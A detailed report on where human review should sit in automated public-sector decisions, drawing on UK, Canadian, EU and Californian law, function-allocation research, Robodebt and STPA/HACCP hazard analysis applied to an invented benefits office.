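The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. In the benefits office, heavy reliance on the fraud score would therefore count against the claim that a caseworker was meaningfully involved, but would not by itself disprove it, because the Act sets no limit on how far a decision can rely on profiling.

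Failing the test now has milder consequences than before. UK organisations may take most significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health data. For example, an office could more easily automate decisions about a benefit that depends only on income than about one that depends on a disability.

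The Act also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A veto window would probably pass this test even if nobody used it, because the test requires only the opportunity. An ordinary benefits office would have a weak case if it relied on an unused veto window, because no one would have been involved in taking the decision.

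Neither test specifies when a person must be involved. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, adds that human review should be timely and competent as well as meaningful. *Unequal Uncertainty* notes criticism that the new framework is ambiguous and encourages token involvement. Organisations have an incentive to describe their processes as meaningfully human, because they then do not have to provide the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

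The government can reduce the ambiguity through regulations. These can describe cases that do or do not involve a person meaningfully, and specify "how and when" an organisation has to provide the safeguards. Regulations could therefore set a fixed intervention point, although the Act itself does not.

### Canada's intervention points and impact levels

Canada's rules for its federal departments come closer to describing a whole process. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. At levels I and II, software can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a department must have "specific human intervention points during the decision-making process", and a person must make the final decision.

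A signature at the end would not satisfy the first half of that rule. If the benefits office were a Canadian department at level III, it could have one caseworker check the income figures after step 2 and another make the decision at step 4. But the directive does not specify how many intervention points a department needs or where to put them, so the office could instead have someone look at the fraud scores.

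The wording may since have become looser. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed replacing "specific human intervention points" with "clearly defined human involvement". It also proposed that people review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and be able to override them. These changes would make reviewers' duties clearer but remove the plain implication that reviewers must carry them out at identifiable points.

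Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, confirms that the amended version still requires a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. It is less clear whether the amended version kept the phrase "intervention points". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the rule in those terms, but it cites the 2023 text.

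Much depends on the level, which departments determine with a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A system that scores 51% to 75% of the risk points is at level III. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.

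Suppose the benefits software scores 90 risk points, or 53%. That puts it at level III, where people must make all 1,000 final decisions a day, which would take 17 caseworkers. The office then improves its audit trails, data checks and privacy protection enough to qualify for the deduction, which lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%. The software is now at level II, and people no longer have to make the final decisions. The improvements may well make the system safer, but they do not make a wrongful refusal easier to reverse.

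The tool also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On the risk questions, a department that has never studied how long its errors last could therefore receive a lower level than one that has found that its errors last for months.

*Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines the software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications for temporary resident visas. The department rated the software at level II, but stated in its assessment that officers still make all refusals and the final decision on each application. It also stated there that officers do not learn the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis.

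An officer cannot draw strongly on a score she never sees, so this arrangement avoids much of the problem in the SCHUFA case. But she also cannot spot a mistake in the analysis, and the sorting could still affect applicants if, for example, one group's files waited longer.

Enforcement is another weakness. Mabkhout points out that the directive gives people affected by a decision no concrete remedy, and that its sanctions apply only within the federal government. Canada's public register lists more than 400 AI systems that departments are considering, developing or using, but departments have published only 32 impact assessments. Mabkhout takes this as a sign that the directive has had limited effect, though not every system without a published assessment violates the directive, because it does not cover all of them.

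### Reserving the harmful outcome for a person

A legislature can also require human involvement only for a particular harmful outcome. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally damaging. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

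This is a gate, because the account must stay open until a person decides to close it. Software can still flag a courier for suspected fraud and recommend closing the account. The worker can then demand an explanation and ask the platform to review the decision, so the directive combines the gate with an after-the-fact review.

California's SB 1120, a 2024 law on health insurance, similarly prevents software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues can make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve care, such as a knee operation.

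SB 1120 goes further than requiring a human reviewer, because it also covers the reviewer's qualifications and the information she must consider. A comparable rule for the benefits office might require a trained caseworker to look at the claimant's payslips before refusing the claim. She could then catch the misread bonus even after step 4.

The office could follow such a rule, since its four caseworkers have time to review every adverse decision, but the notices would have to go out later. The rule would not help claimants whose award was too low unless the law treated an underpayment as adverse. SB 1120 partly addresses this problem by covering modifications as well as denials.

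### Certainty, evasion and long workflows

The same office would have very different work to do under each kind of rule.

| Where the law places the person | What the benefits office would need | How it might avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|
| In "the decision" (GDPR) | A caseworker who really takes part, or an exception with safeguards | Treat an influential score as mere preparation |
| During the process and in the final decision (Canada, levels III and IV) | Earlier involvement, and people to make all 1,000 final decisions | Obtain a lower impact level |
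| In one adverse outcome (Platform Work Directive, SB 1120) | People to make about 200 adverse decisions | Cause the same harm through an outcome the law does not name |

Rules about adverse outcomes are the easiest to check. An inspector can go through a list of closed accounts and look for the person who decided each closure. Under the GDPR or the UK Act, the inspector would first have to identify the decision and then judge whether a person's part in it was meaningful. Canada's final-decision rule is also easy to check once a department has its impact level, but that level depends on the department's own answers to dozens of questions about its system.

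Splitting a process is especially risky when the law applies to "the decision", because whoever controls an early step can claim that the decision happens later. SCHUFA ruled out one version of that argument. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports decisions "at any point in the decision-making process", even if an officer makes the final one. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act classify linked systems as one for a similar reason.

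A rule triggered by an adverse outcome is harder to avoid by splitting a decision into steps, but an office can sometimes cause the same harm under another name. Suppose the benefits software asks for a missing payslip and automatically closes the application after seven days without a reply. The claimant gets no money, but the office can say that nobody refused the claim. Similarly, a rule about ending entitlement would not have covered HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit. The Platform Work Directive is better drafted because it names suspensions and also covers decisions of equivalent detriment, which might include keeping an account open but giving it no work.

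Canada's 2023 wording is the most promising for long workflows because it allows for the possibility that a final reviewer comes too late to find an early error. However, it does not help the office choose among the earlier steps. A rule about an adverse outcome works however many steps come before it, but the reviewer receives all the mistakes made in those steps and may accept them if the law does not require her to check the original documents.

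### Should a law name the step at all?

A good argument for open standards like Article 14 is that legislators do not know how each workflow operates, and the most useful place for a person depends on where the workflow's errors arise. An office with an unreliable payslip reader may need a check after step 2, but a law requiring review of every final decision would leave its caseworkers no time for that check. Organisations also redesign their software much more often than legislatures amend statutes.

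Requiring human involvement at a particular step can also make a bad system look acceptable. The EDPS checklist warns that oversight cannot make up for a fundamentally flawed system. If software needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS considers it unfit for use until someone fixes the problem. An office that satisfies a detailed rule about reviewing refusals could be tempted to leave the payslip reader as it is.

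On the other side, an open standard leaves the choice to the organisation that pays for the reviewers. An office with four caseworkers has an incentive to conclude that four are enough for its risks. A claimant who wants to challenge that conclusion needs to know how the workflow operates and where its errors come from, and the office holds most of that information. If the law names the step a person must perform, she only has to ask who refused her claim. The office can also work out its staffing in advance, as in the example of 200 adverse decisions.

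A person can carry out the step a law requires without reviewing the case carefully. Mabkhout criticises the Canadian directive for requiring a human to make the final decision without addressing automation bias, and the same problem arises when a platform manager closes every account the software flags. SB 1120 does more to address this by specifying what the reviewer must consider, although an insurer could still give the reviewer too little time to do so properly.

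The case for naming a step in law is strongest where legislators can identify a serious harm without knowing how the software works. They know that stopping someone's benefits can do lasting damage, so they can require a person to approve that decision, as the AI Act already requires two people to confirm a biometric match. They are much less able to judge whether another person should check the income figure or the fraud score beforehand. For those earlier steps, an open-ended standard makes more sense, provided the benefits office has to explain its choice of checks to someone who can challenge it.

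## Function allocation: deciding what people and machines each do

Function allocation is the oldest method for a benefits office that has to choose its checks and explain the choice. It is the design task of deciding which functions go to people, which go to machines, and who is responsible for each. A function is something that has to be done, such as establishing a claimant's income, described without assuming who or what will do it.

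To allocate functions, designers list them, assign each to a person or a machine, look at the resulting human job as a whole, and revise the assignments if nobody could do that job properly. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with the questions of whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, someone has to divide the work. The invented office could automate everything but doesn't have to, so someone must divide its work.

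### Fitts's list

The American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on air traffic control that contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them all. In shortened form, they are:

| People were better at | The machines of 1951 were better at |
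|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information for a moment, then wiping it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

A designer compares each function with the two columns and assigns it to a person or a machine. In the benefits office, calculating income, sending notices and releasing payments would go to the machine. Reading a crumpled payslip would have gone to a person in 1951, because it depends on recognising patterns. The entitlement decision would be split between them, because applying the benefit rules is deduction but deciding whether to believe a claimant's account of a missing payslip takes judgement.

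Fitts's team knew that the list would become outdated and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Software now reads payslips, and AI does some of the work in the left-hand column. An office that followed the list literally would therefore give its caseworkers less to do with each new version of the software, even where a person's role is to hear the claimant's side, which has little to do with who calculates better.

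De Winter and Dodou defend the list because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. They treat it as a scientific theory that explains allocations designers have already made, and say it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. Their defense is therefore little help to an office still deciding what to automate. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

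### Can anyone divide work by comparing strengths?

In 1963 the critic Jordan accepted the facts in lists comparing people with machines but objected to the comparison itself. To compare a caseworker with a machine, a designer has to describe her work in a machine's terms. Once that description is exact, an engineer can build a machine to do the work, so the method tends towards designing people out. Jordan thought that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them misses this.

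De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox does not arise, because the 1951 list credits people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody could describe mechanically. This reply is weaker now than it would have been in 1951 because, as they acknowledge, machine learning has brought inductive reasoning into computers.

Dekker and Woods (2002) make a different objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that a machine cannot take over a person's function and leave everything else unchanged, because automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. For example, a caseworker who used to add up payslips now checks totals she did not calculate. She sees fewer payslips, so after a year or two she may be slower to notice an odd one. Instead of asking who does what, Dekker and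 Woods would ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

Engineers have found it hard to act on theories of complementarity, which, according to De Winter and Dodou, give no explicit answer on whether to automate a function. They cite Lintern's view that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. They also cite Sheridan, who thought the meaning of human–machine cooperation still needed working out in useful terms. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report had already warned about lost skills, giving the example of a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot. The report also urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down.

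Dekker and Woods seem right about the effects, and their objection is a good reason not to stop once every function has been assigned. But the benefits office still has to settle who decides each claim at 16:00. It can assign the work and then examine how that changes the caseworkers' job, which is the third part of the procedure.

### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) allows for many more options than Fitts's list, which offers only person or machine. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can automate each stage to a different degree. In the benefits office, step 1 acquires information, steps 2 and 3 analyse it, step 4 selects the decision, and steps 5 and 6 carry it out.

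Their scale for the degree of automation has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
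| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

At level 5, a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out, and at level 6, a person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, a person can review the action afterward, but at level 8, they can do so only if they think to ask about it.

The designer proposes a level for each stage and considers how it would affect people's workload, awareness of what is going on, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer then adjusts the levels based on how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be. The result is a profile with one level per stage. The benefits office could leave its software at level 7 for reading documents and calculating income, and lower it to level 5 for refusals.

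The scale describes only the computer's part, so a careful approval and a routine click both count as level 5.

### Where more automation starts to hurt

A meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, from 1990 onwards, that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as monitoring an industrial process, controlling air traffic and directing drones. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is +1 when the most automated condition always ranks highest and −1 when it always ranks lowest.

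| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Side task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Side task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved results when the automation worked, but worsened them when it failed and people had to take over. Workload fell, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in two experiments workload rose strongly.

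Six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting the decision are the most relevant to choosing an intervention point. With that change, routine performance tended to improve (tau = +0.68), but performance after a breakdown tended to worsen (tau = −0.90). People who no longer chose the action were much worse at choosing it when they suddenly had to. In the benefits office, this boundary lies between steps 3 and 4, which is a reason to keep caseworkers making at least some of the decisions.

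The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Tau also measures only how consistently the difference went one way, not how large it was. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students, and in the breakdown tests the automation stopped working altogether. By contrast, software that misreads a payslip keeps running, and nobody knows they need to take over. The result therefore applies best when the benefits software is down and four caseworkers have to decide claims unaided.

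Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, who worked on several of the pooled experiments, that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often differ from real-life observations. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real workplaces face instead of constrained, artificial tasks.

Newer research has looked at allocations that change during the work. In such an "adaptive" system, the software might take on more cases when the queue is long and pass more to caseworkers when it is short. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance. If a benefits office shifts the division of work from hour to hour, it has to record who or what decided each claim so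 that it can give a clear answer to claimants who ask. A factory might not need such a record.

### The nuclear control room

Nuclear engineers use function allocation in a form that outsiders can inspect. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the criteria that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use to review a company's design work. It is guidance for reviewers, but a company that wants a licence has good reason to follow it.

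The designers start from the plant's goals, which are to protect the public and to generate power. They break these into high-level functions, such as removing heat from the reactor, and then into processes, systems and components, until they reach individual pieces of equipment or human actions. For each high-level function, they specify its purpose, the conditions that show it is needed, and the signs that it is available, is operating, is achieving its purpose and can be stopped.

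A benefits office may use software with a function called "calculate income" without ever having asked what would show that the function was achieving its purpose. One possible sign is that a claimant's calculated income is close to last month's. If the software treats a yearly bonus of €2,400 as monthly pay, it overstates her monthly income by €2,200, and comparing the result with last month's would show the jump.

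Next, the designers choose one of five levels for each function: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception or full automation. Under operation by consent, the automation takes over when staff direct it to, and they supervise it closely. Under operation by exception, it runs by itself except in situations the designers have already defined as needing a person.

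Designers must also give a technical basis for every choice. Reasons to automate a function include repetition, a need for very precise control and a very short response time. If a pump failure requires action within seconds, for example, an operator is unlikely to notice and respond in time. Designers should give a function to people when it depends on human knowledge and judgement, or when people would otherwise lose track of the situation or be bored. Designers can also consider cost, regulation and experience from earlier plants.

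The NRC then expects the company to check the assignments as a whole, because duties that are reasonable individually may interfere with one another when combined. The company therefore has to describe the overall human role, including monitoring automatic functions, detecting failures and taking over. It keeps the analysis current until the plant closes, so that anyone who later changes a system can see how the change affects the operators' job.

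The result is a full set of functional requirements, with a performer and a written reason for each function. The reasons can still be poor, and the list of acceptable factors includes "cost". Even so, a claimant's lawyer or an auditor could dispute a written reason, but not a statement that the office keeps a human in the loop.

### Answering for what a machine does

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) set out requirements that any acceptable allocation must meet, rather than looking for a single best one. Each person or machine must be able to perform each of its functions, and all of them together under realistic conditions. The coordination that the allocation creates must be manageable, and the allocation must suit how the work unfolds over time. Designers should also choose the allocation deliberately, before anyone builds the software and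 screens around it.

They contrast this with "leftover" allocation, in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and people do the rest. People are often left with the unusual cases and with watching the machine. They are bad at watching machines, and the remaining tasks may not form a coherent job.

The requirements also expose a problem with responsibility. When a manager gives a task to a colleague, the manager normally considers both whether the colleague can do it and whether the colleague will answer for it. With a machine, designers tend to consider only the first. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, define authority as being the one who has to carry out a task, and responsibility as being accountable for its outcome. A mismatch arises when these belong to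 different parties. (Article 26 of the AI Act uses "authority" in another sense, for an overseer's power to act.)

Software cannot be accountable, so a person has to answer for every automated step that affects someone, even though the software performed it. She has to find out what the software did, monitor it and perhaps intervene. If she lacks the time or knowledge to do that, she has to trust the software, and others will blame her for its errors.

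Ijtsma and colleagues simulated how much extra work this creates. Their model had one air traffic controller and three aircraft, each with a flight crew, approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. They divided the work into eight groups of actions, such as controlling speed, and tested all 25 combinations of five ways to assign who carried out the actions and five ways to assign who was responsible for them. The program added a monitoring action whenever one agent carried out an action and another was responsible for it.

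The total demand on the crews and the controller depended more on who was responsible than on who acted. The model assumed that monitoring occurs, so the simulation cannot prove that mismatches cause it. The model also assumed that everyone acts at once and makes no mistakes. The simulation can show how the extra work adds up and when it bunches together. For a benefits office, automating five steps may therefore save much less time than expected if a person is still responsible for all five and takes that duty seriously.

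### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and moved online the next year, removed officers from one step of a benefits process. The government compared the annual income on people's tax records with what they had told the benefits agency, Centrelink. Because Centrelink pays by the fortnight, someone had to establish what a person had earned in each fortnight. Compliance officers had usually done this by asking the person or the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the agency left most of this work to the recipients. If they did not supply the details, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treat any difference as a debt.

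Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would flag her for concealing A$500 in every fortnight she was unemployed.

The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

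The scheme automated an easier function than the one the officers had performed. The software divided annual income by 26, which does not establish what a person earned in a given fortnight. Recipients had to establish that themselves, and some had to look for payslips that were years old. A plan that listed only officers and software would not have shown that recipients had taken on this work.

Keeping the officers could have prevented the debts only if their job had still included finding out the real figures. Averaging was the wrong rule, and officers told to apply it would have produced the same debts more slowly.

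### Working out what each side needs from the other

Interdependence analysis deals more directly with Dekker and Woods's question about how people and machines get along. *Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, sets out the method, mainly for people working with robots. The analyst lists the capacities a task requires and, for each one, rates whether each possible performer can do it alone, can do it but not with complete reliability, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it at all. The analyst then rates whether help from the others would be necessary, would make the result more reliable, would only save time, or is impossible.

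Where a person or machine needs or would benefit from the other's help, the design must let each observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

Software can read payslips alone, for example, but it would be more reliable with a caseworker's help. To help, she needs three things that an "approve" button for the final decision doesn't provide: a view of the payslip beside the figure the software took from it, knowledge of which kinds of payslip the software tends to misread, and a way to correct the figure and rerun the later steps.

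The method takes more work than Fitts's list, since the analyst has to consider each combination of performer and helper. Besides a division of labour, it produces requirements for the software and the screen, so it is most useful before the office orders either. It does not address who is accountable, so the office needs a separate column for that.

### An allocation table for the benefits office

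The table below is a first attempt at allocating functions in the invented office, which for this purpose also has a team leader and a payments manager. It assigns the 200 adverse decisions to caseworkers because the decisions may need judgement, a mistake does serious harm, and the experiments suggest keeping people involved in selecting decisions.

| Step | Who performs it | Who answers for it | Who may block or change it |
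|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read documents | Software | Team leader | Caseworker, for one case |
| 2. Calculate income | Software | Team leader | Caseworker, for one case |
| 3. Score fraud risk | Software | Team leader | Team leader, by turning the score off |
| 4. Decide 800 other cases | Software | Team leader | Caseworker, for one case |
| 4. Decide 200 adverse cases | Caseworker, from the software's proposal | The same caseworker | Team leader |
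| 5. Send notice | Software | Team leader | Caseworker, for one notice |
| 6. Release or stop payment | Payment program | Payments manager | Caseworker for one payment, payments manager for all |

*Models for responsibility assignment* recommends mapping who is responsible for what, to find responsibilities that nobody holds, that the wrong party holds, or that overload someone. The team leader is overloaded because she answers for 1,000 income figures and 1,000 fraud scores a day, none of which she produces.

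A less obvious fault is that responsibility for the adverse cases is split. The caseworker answers for the refusal and the team leader for the income figure behind it, so if the software misreads a bonus, each could reasonably think the other was supposed to check it. The office could revise the table so that in the 200 adverse cases the caseworker also answers for the income figure, with the payslip on her screen. She would still be answering for something the software did, but she could check it.

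The office should also add a row for supplying missing payslips, a function the claimant performs. Robodebt shows the danger of leaving that row out. Someone in the office should be responsible for what happens when no payslip arrives.

Even after these revisions, the table has no column for time or workload. Once the four caseworkers have dealt with the 200 adverse cases, they have 320 minutes left between them, or 24 seconds for each of the other 800 decisions. They may block any of these decisions but could hardly examine them in that time. The table doesn't show this, because its entry is "may block" however much time a caseworker has.

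The daily total understates the problem because the software doesn't propose the adverse cases until 16:00. If all four caseworkers start then, with 50 cases each and no breaks, they will finish at 22:40. When the payment program runs at 22:00, 20 cases will still have no decision, and the table has no rule for whether to pay them.

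## Hazard analysis: finding the steps where an error must be stopped

The missing rule for the 20 adverse cases still undecided at 22:00 points to a weakness of function allocation. The method starts with the work an office has to do, so analysts can easily overlook what happens when nobody finishes that work. In hazard analysis, safety engineers start with a harm they want to prevent, work back to the actions and conditions that could cause it, and put checks where they would stop those causes from leading to the harm.

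The AI Act requires providers to identify risks and adopt measures against them, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Three established techniques could help an office choose its intervention points. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) traces a harm through a whole organisation. Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) identifies the decisive steps in food production. Hold points, from nuclear quality assurance, make a chosen check binding.

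### Losses and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry out an STPA. The method treats safety as a problem of control, whereas older techniques trace an accident back through a chain of failures. STPA therefore also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, Robodebt's software could divide annual income by 26 without error and still produce unlawful debts.

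The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything of value that the people concerned are not prepared to lose. They need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness and loss of reputation as examples. The benefits office might list three:

- L-1: A claimant cannot pay for food, rent or other essentials.
- L-2: A claimant loses the chance to challenge a decision.
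- L-3: The office loses public money.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A chemical plant cannot control the wind, but it can control whether toxic gas escapes. Similarly, the office cannot control whether a claimant has savings or when her rent is due, but it can control whether she gets the money she is entitled to. Its hazards might be:

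- H-1: The workflow withholds money from a claimant who is entitled to it (L-1).
- H-2: The workflow pays someone who is not entitled (L-3).
- H-3: The workflow acts against a claimant before she has had a chance to respond (L-1, L-2).

"The payslip reader fails" is one possible cause of H-1, so it does not belong on this list. Naming it this early would draw attention away from the other causes.

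Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint. For H-1, the workflow must pay entitled claimants in full and on time. Analysts can also write a constraint for when prevention fails. If the workflow has withheld money from an entitled claimant, the office must discover the error and restore the money before she misses a bill. The office therefore needs an intervention point before 22:00 to prevent the hazard and an after-the-fact review to find and restore any money withheld.

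Which losses an office chooses to prevent affects where a check can go. If the office counts the distress of reading that a benefit has ended as a loss, as well as the missing money, a caseworker has to correct a wrongful stop before the notice goes out.

### What the caseworker needs to see

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down and feedback runs up. In the benefits office, the team leader directs the caseworkers, who can override the decision software, which instructs the payment program. An arrow means only that a command is possible, since people may not use it and software may not carry it out.

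Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. The *STPA Handbook* mentions feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. For example, if claimants' calls go to a phone team that cannot hold or restore a payment, the people who hear about a mistake first cannot correct it.

Analysts use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. An aircraft's brake controller, for instance, has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs feedback that shows when the aircraft is skidding, such as wheel speeds. The same reasoning works for a caseworker who has to prevent wrongful stops.

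| What she has to do | What she has to know | What the office has to show her |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a stop if the claimant is entitled | What the claimant really earns | The payslips, the software's figure and last month's figure |
| Wait if a document is missing | Whether the claimant has had time to reply | When the office asked for it, and anything received since |
| Act before the money is due | How long she has left | The time of the payment run |
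| Try again if a cancellation fails | Whether the payment will now go out | Confirmation from the payment program |

Interdependence analysis also led to the requirement for a payslip beside the software's figure, but the last two rows are new. The confirmation has to come from the payment program because the decision screen could show "cancelled" even if that program never received the message. According to the handbook, assuming that an earlier command worked is a common flaw, especially when no feedback would show that it had failed.

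### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Analysts next consider four ways each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it would cause harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it last too long or end too soon. The table applies these to two commands.

| Problem | The software stops a payment | A caseworker cancels the stop |
|---|---|---|
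| Not given | Payments continue after entitlement has ended (H-2) | She leaves the stop in place although the claimant is entitled (H-1) |
| Given | The claimant is entitled (H-1) | The claimant is not entitled (H-2) |
| Wrong time or order | The stop comes before the claimant's deadline for sending a payslip (H-3) | She cancels it after the payment run (H-1) |
| Wrong duration | The stop continues after the claimant has proved her entitlement (H-1) | Does not apply, because cancelling is a single act |

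Every entry needs a context, because stopping a payment is sometimes correct. The context must be the actual situation, not the controller's information about it. "The software stops the payment while the claimant is entitled to it" is a good entry. "The software stops the payment because it calculates that the claimant's income has risen" mixes the action with one of its causes, which the analysts look for later.

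STPA assumes the worst case, so an entry stays on the list even when a safeguard already exists. The office must list the wrongful stop even if a caseworker reviews every stop, because she might be off sick or miss the error.

### From causes to constraints

For each unsafe action, the analysts work out how it could come about. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, obeyed another controller's bad command or held a false belief. They also look for ways in which a correct command could fail to take effect. For "payment wrongly stopped", the results might include these:

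| How it could happen | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The software counts a yearly bonus as monthly pay | The software must not base an adverse decision on an unexplained jump in income |
| The claimant sent her payslip in time, but it is waiting in a queue and the software treats it as missing | The software must not count a document as missing until the office has cleared the queue |
| The caseworker sees only the income figure, which agrees with the decision | The office must show her the payslips before she can confirm an adverse decision |
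| The caseworker cancels the stop, but the payment program has already loaded its list | The payment program must accept cancellations until it releases the money, or visibly reject them |
| The payment program receives no decision and treats the blank as a stop | The payment program must not stop an existing payment without a confirmed decision |

The last constraint provides the missing rule for those among the 20 who already receive a benefit. They get their usual payment at 22:00, and the office accepts that it may have to recover some of the money. New applicants have no usual payment to continue, so the office still needs a separate rule for them, such as an emergency advance.

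*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to machine-learning software, assigns at least one controller to each constraint that developers decide to address. The controller can be an automated safeguard or a human supervisor, so not every constraint requires a person. In the benefits office, software can detect that someone's income has jumped, and a caseworker can then look at the payslip to see why. This suggests an intervention point after step 2 for unusual income figures, and a gate after step 4 where a caseworker confirms each adverse decision.

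A constraint can also apply to the oversight itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to study how people could lose control of advanced AI. One of its constraints requires safeguards and oversight to always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. On a much smaller scale, if an update lets the benefits software decide claims from self-employed people, the office should keep that function off until its caseworkers can check business accounts as well as payslips.

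### Choosing a critical control point

HACCP is narrower than STPA and easier to apply. A food business draws its process as a series of steps, lists the significant hazards, and looks for the steps at which control is essential. These are its critical control points. It can find them with a decision tree of four questions, which it applies to one hazard at one step at a time:

1. Can general good practice, such as routine cleaning, control the hazard at this step? If so, this is not a critical control point.
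2. Is there a specific control measure at this step? If not, this is not a critical control point, and the business looks at later steps. If no step has one, it must change the process or the product.
3. Will a later step remove the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, that later step should be the critical control point.
4. Can this step do so? If it can, it is a critical control point. If not, the business must change the step, the process or the product.

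Cooking chicken is a critical control point for salmonella, because if it fails, no later step will make the chicken safe. Thorough cooking will kill any salmonella present when the raw chicken is cut up, so cutting is not a critical control point.

One hazard in the benefits office is that a misread payslip makes someone's income look too high and she wrongly loses her payment. If general good practice, such as testing the software before each update, reduces these errors but not by enough, the answer to question 1 is no at every step.

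| Step | Specific control here? | Will a later step control it? | Critical control point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Calculate income | Yes, compare the figure with the payslip | Yes, if the reviewer at step 4 reads the payslip | No |
| 3. Score fraud risk | No | | No |
| 4. Decide entitlement | Yes, a caseworker reviews the adverse decision and the payslip | No | Yes |
| 5. Send notice | No, although the claimant may notice the error and phone | | No |
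| 6. Release or stop payment | No, the payment program cannot tell that the income is wrong | | No |

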